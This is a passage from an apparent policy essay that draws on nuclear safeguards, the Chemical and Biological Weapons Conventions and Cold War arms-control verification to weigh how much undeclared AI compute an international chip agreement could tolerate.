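Better counting also doesn't remove a rival's suspicion. Nakhleh (1997), in *Addressing the Implications of the Japanese Fuel Cycle Through Transparency*, recommends that Japan publish more about its plants than safeguards require, because its plutonium had alarmed its neighbours. Japan had already published its stock of separated plutonium, about 13 tonnes, two-thirds of it in Britain and France. Some twenty years after the Tokai scandal, the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman who still complained about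 the size of Japan's declared stockpile. Similarly, a government worried by another country's millions of declared chips won't be much reassured to learn that only 100 are missing.

### Iraq and the sites that nobody declared

Iraq did far more damage to safeguards than any of these gaps. It belonged to the NPT and accepted regular inspections, but also ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Baker writes that the system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in every case the programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

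*International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (1997) describes how the secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea made many states more uneasy about relying on the IAEA. In *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment summarises its conclusion that the IAEA's traditional task, detecting misuse of known material and sites, addressed "probably not the most important part" of the problem.

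Member states responded differently to the two failures. They left the significant quantity unchanged, but after Iraq they expanded the inspectors' powers. A review called Programme 93+2 led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary addition to a state's existing safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* explains that a state with a protocol must report on everything from uranium mines to waste and admit inspectors to suspect sites at short notice. The protocol's main innovation was to give inspectors more authority to look for undeclared activities. Baker finds no known major failure where this stronger system applies.

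Judging by how states responded, the missed facilities damaged trust much more than the loose number did. This supports the frontier-only side, provided that an agreement can find large secret sites. Iraq's programme was exactly what safeguards were meant to catch. The equivalent for chips would be a secret site large enough to train a forbidden model, and governments might still be able to hide a site with up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If a frontier-only agreement missed such a site, a careful explanation of its tolerance would not protect its reputation.

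Critics can also point out that a tolerance for chips covers undeclared stocks, while the IAEA's threshold applies mostly to material it already monitors. Accepting 79,000 chips at unknown locations is therefore more like accepting an undeclared facility than accepting unmeasured residue in a monitored plant. The nuclear record doesn't show that states would be comfortable with that number. It suggests that access and information would reassure them, since they demanded both in response to Iraq and didn't ask for a smaller threshold.

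A drawback of concentrating on declared material was that much of the inspection effort in the mid-1990s went to Japan, Germany and Canada, simply because they had the largest civil nuclear industries. The IAEA's statute forbids it to discriminate between members, and its safeguards budget had hardly grown in real terms since 1985. A chip inspectorate that tried to resolve every small discrepancy could likewise spend most of its time at Amazon and Microsoft.

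The nuclear record contains little evidence that states treat a tolerance as permission to divert material. The states caught with secret programmes mostly built separate facilities rather than skimming 7 kilograms at a time from inspected plants. The fuel company executive said in 1994 that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site. She had an interest in saying so, and a successful small diversion would not have been detected, but no evidence has emerged that states routinely used the allowance.

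### Chemical weapons: inspectors for tonnes, police for grams

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for leaving small-scale misuse to other controls. Many dangerous chemicals are also used to make plastics, medicines or pesticides, and inspectors could not visit every laboratory. The Convention therefore lists chemicals in three schedules, and its Verification Annex sets quantities below which a site need not declare its work or undergo routine inspections.

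| Chemicals | Declaration required above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons such as sarin, with few peaceful uses | 100 grams, for medical and research laboratories | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited industrial use | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

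*Simplified from the Verification Annex.*

Mixtures that contain only a low concentration of a listed chemical are also exempt. The Convention left members to agree on the limits, and they did not settle the one for the most sensitive part of Schedule 2 until 2009. Drafters of an AI agreement who leave the tolerance to be settled later could face a similar delay.

The quantity thresholds determine only what must be declared and inspected. The Convention bans any amount of a toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and it requires members to make that ban part of their criminal law. In practice, international inspectors monitor chemical plants, while national police handle individuals who try to make weapons themselves. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 extended this idea to all states, requiring each to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons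 and to control the materials used to make them.

The need for national law was already clear before the Convention took effect. In March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until the following month. But national law has limits. UN-backed investigators found that the Islamic State group used mustard agent in Syria in 2015, in territory where no government could enforce the ban.

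The Convention has done very well on large stocks. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. No state has left, and few people attack the treaty for letting a laboratory make 99 grams of a highly dangerous chemical without reporting it. That is strong evidence against the idea that a published threshold must look like permission for whatever falls below it.

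The worst breaches involved governments. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but investigators held it responsible for a sarin attack in 2017 that killed dozens of people. Inspectors certified in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. An assassination needs so little nerve agent that no plausible inspection of factories would have prevented the attack.

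International inspectors look for large quantities and national police look for criminals, so neither is likely to stop a government that wants a small quantity for itself. A frontier-only chip agreement would have the same gap, since a government could run a stolen or open-weight model on a few hundred undeclared chips. The Convention's members could at least call the poisoning a violation, and they added Novichok agents to the schedules in 2019. If a frontier-only agreement didn't cover misuse, its members couldn't call misuse a violation. The chemical precedent supports leaving small quantities out of the count while prohibiting misuse at any scale.

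### Violations that matter in time to respond

During the Cold War, American officials asked how much cheating they could safely miss, and called their answer "effective verification". In 1988, Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator, explained it to senators considering a treaty to eliminate Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles. He said the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit. A few hidden missiles would break the treaty without changing the outcome of a war.

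Wasil, Reed and colleagues propose a similar standard for AI in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They want to detect a violation before a state gains "any meaningful unauthorized advantage", though they also want detection to be very likely. Their standard makes time as important as the number of chips. A violator with 79,000 H100s needs a year to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. If inspectors could always find the project within six months and the parties could stop it within another three, the parties could tolerate about 105,000 chips. If stopping it took a year instead of three months, the limit would be about 53,000.

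The standard suits training better than misuse. A forbidden training run takes months and doesn't produce a finished model until late in the process, so other states have time to act. A cyberattack may be over in days, so learning about it a month later helps investigators but is too late to stop the attacker from benefiting.

Opponents never fully accepted that small violations could be ignored. They argued that a state willing to cheat on a minor matter couldn't be trusted on a major one, and that leaving one violation unpunished would invite more. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence didn't allow one. The radar was years from completion, and many experts thought it had little military value, but the United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while it stood. In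 1989, the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

A hidden stock of missiles caused less trouble. In 1990, it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria held dozens of Soviet-made missiles of a type that the intermediate-range treaty required the superpowers to destroy. Moscow had transferred them and not told American negotiators. American officials were angry, but the Senate approved the next major arms treaty by a large majority in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Relations between the two sides evidently affected the response more than the number of missiles did.

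The same treaty later collapsed over a different missile. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after Russia had deployed some. American intelligence had detected the violation, so verification had worked, but the attempt to bring Russia back into compliance failed. Even a small breach can therefore wreck an agreement, as critics of a loose tolerance argue. But the breaches that did so were deliberate and known, and a stricter count would have exposed more of them without settling how to respond.

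Baker's history gives both sides some support. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their earliest limits mainly by satellite, and they accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for the more sensitive long-range ones. A chip agreement could likewise begin with a loose tolerance and tighten it as inspectors gained experience, but only if the early version caught the violations it was meant to catch.

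### Biology, where almost any quantity matters

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins in "quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It sets no numerical limits and provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

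Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The negotiations collapsed that year, and members have never agreed on a replacement.

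Much of the problem was that a violator can grow a weapon from a single vial, in the same kind of equipment that makes vaccines, then destroy the stock and grow it again. An inspector therefore can't learn much by measuring how much is in the freezer. Misuse of AI models looks similar, because an operator can copy the weights without limit, run them on ordinary servers, and delete them before inspectors arrive.

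But small quantities were only part of the reason verification failed. The European Union and many other governments supported the protocol, which aimed to make cheating riskier and didn't promise to detect every vial. The United States judged the draft by whether it could verify compliance, a standard that almost any affordable system for biology would fail. A different American government might have accepted a system with modest aims. Daley's warning about rising demands for proof describes this history fairly well.

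The Convention has survived without verification, and nearly every state belongs to it. Its members still accuse one another of secret programmes and have no trusted way to settle the accusations. A treaty can therefore keep its members while providing very little assurance. That would not be enough for a frontier-only agreement, which is supposed to convince rivals that they can safely slow down. The Convention's record should equally worry critics who want chip accounting to rule out misuse, because their demand would bring the same difficulty of verification into an agreement that might otherwise be verifiable.

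### Where chips differ from plutonium

All of these comparisons depend on a hidden stock staying roughly as dangerous as when it was hidden. Plutonium nearly does, since the main isotope in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years. AI chips probably last three to six years in use, and newer chips soon outperform them. Inspectors who control the factories could therefore wait for a hidden stock of chips to wear out, which nuclear inspectors cannot do with plutonium.

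Better software increases what the surviving chips can do, and it does so faster than failures reduce their number. Suppose a state hides 79,000 H100s, a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, about 52,000 chips would be left, but they could do what 4.2 million could have done at the start. The failure rate is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the hidden project learns about every improvement. The chips would have to fail extremely quickly to offset progress at that rate.

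There is also no agreed physical minimum for dangerous AI. Nuclear physicists' estimates of the minimum for a bomb differed by a factor of eight, but the physicists could test these estimates against calculations and past explosions. The published caps on AI training differ by a factor of a thousand, and no experiment has shown which of them, if any, marks the point where a model becomes catastrophic. Governments could defend 8 kilograms as roughly a bomb's worth, even when critics said it was too high, but a tolerance of 79,000 chips depends on a judgement about an AI system that nobody has built.

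That makes the number more likely to turn out wrong, and treaty members are slow to correct such numbers. The IAEA traces its plutonium figure to a 1967 UN document, and the figure had not changed 55 years later. The chemical schedules went unchanged for more than two decades, until after the Salisbury poisoning. A chip tolerance would need to be lowered about once a year to keep pace with better algorithms.
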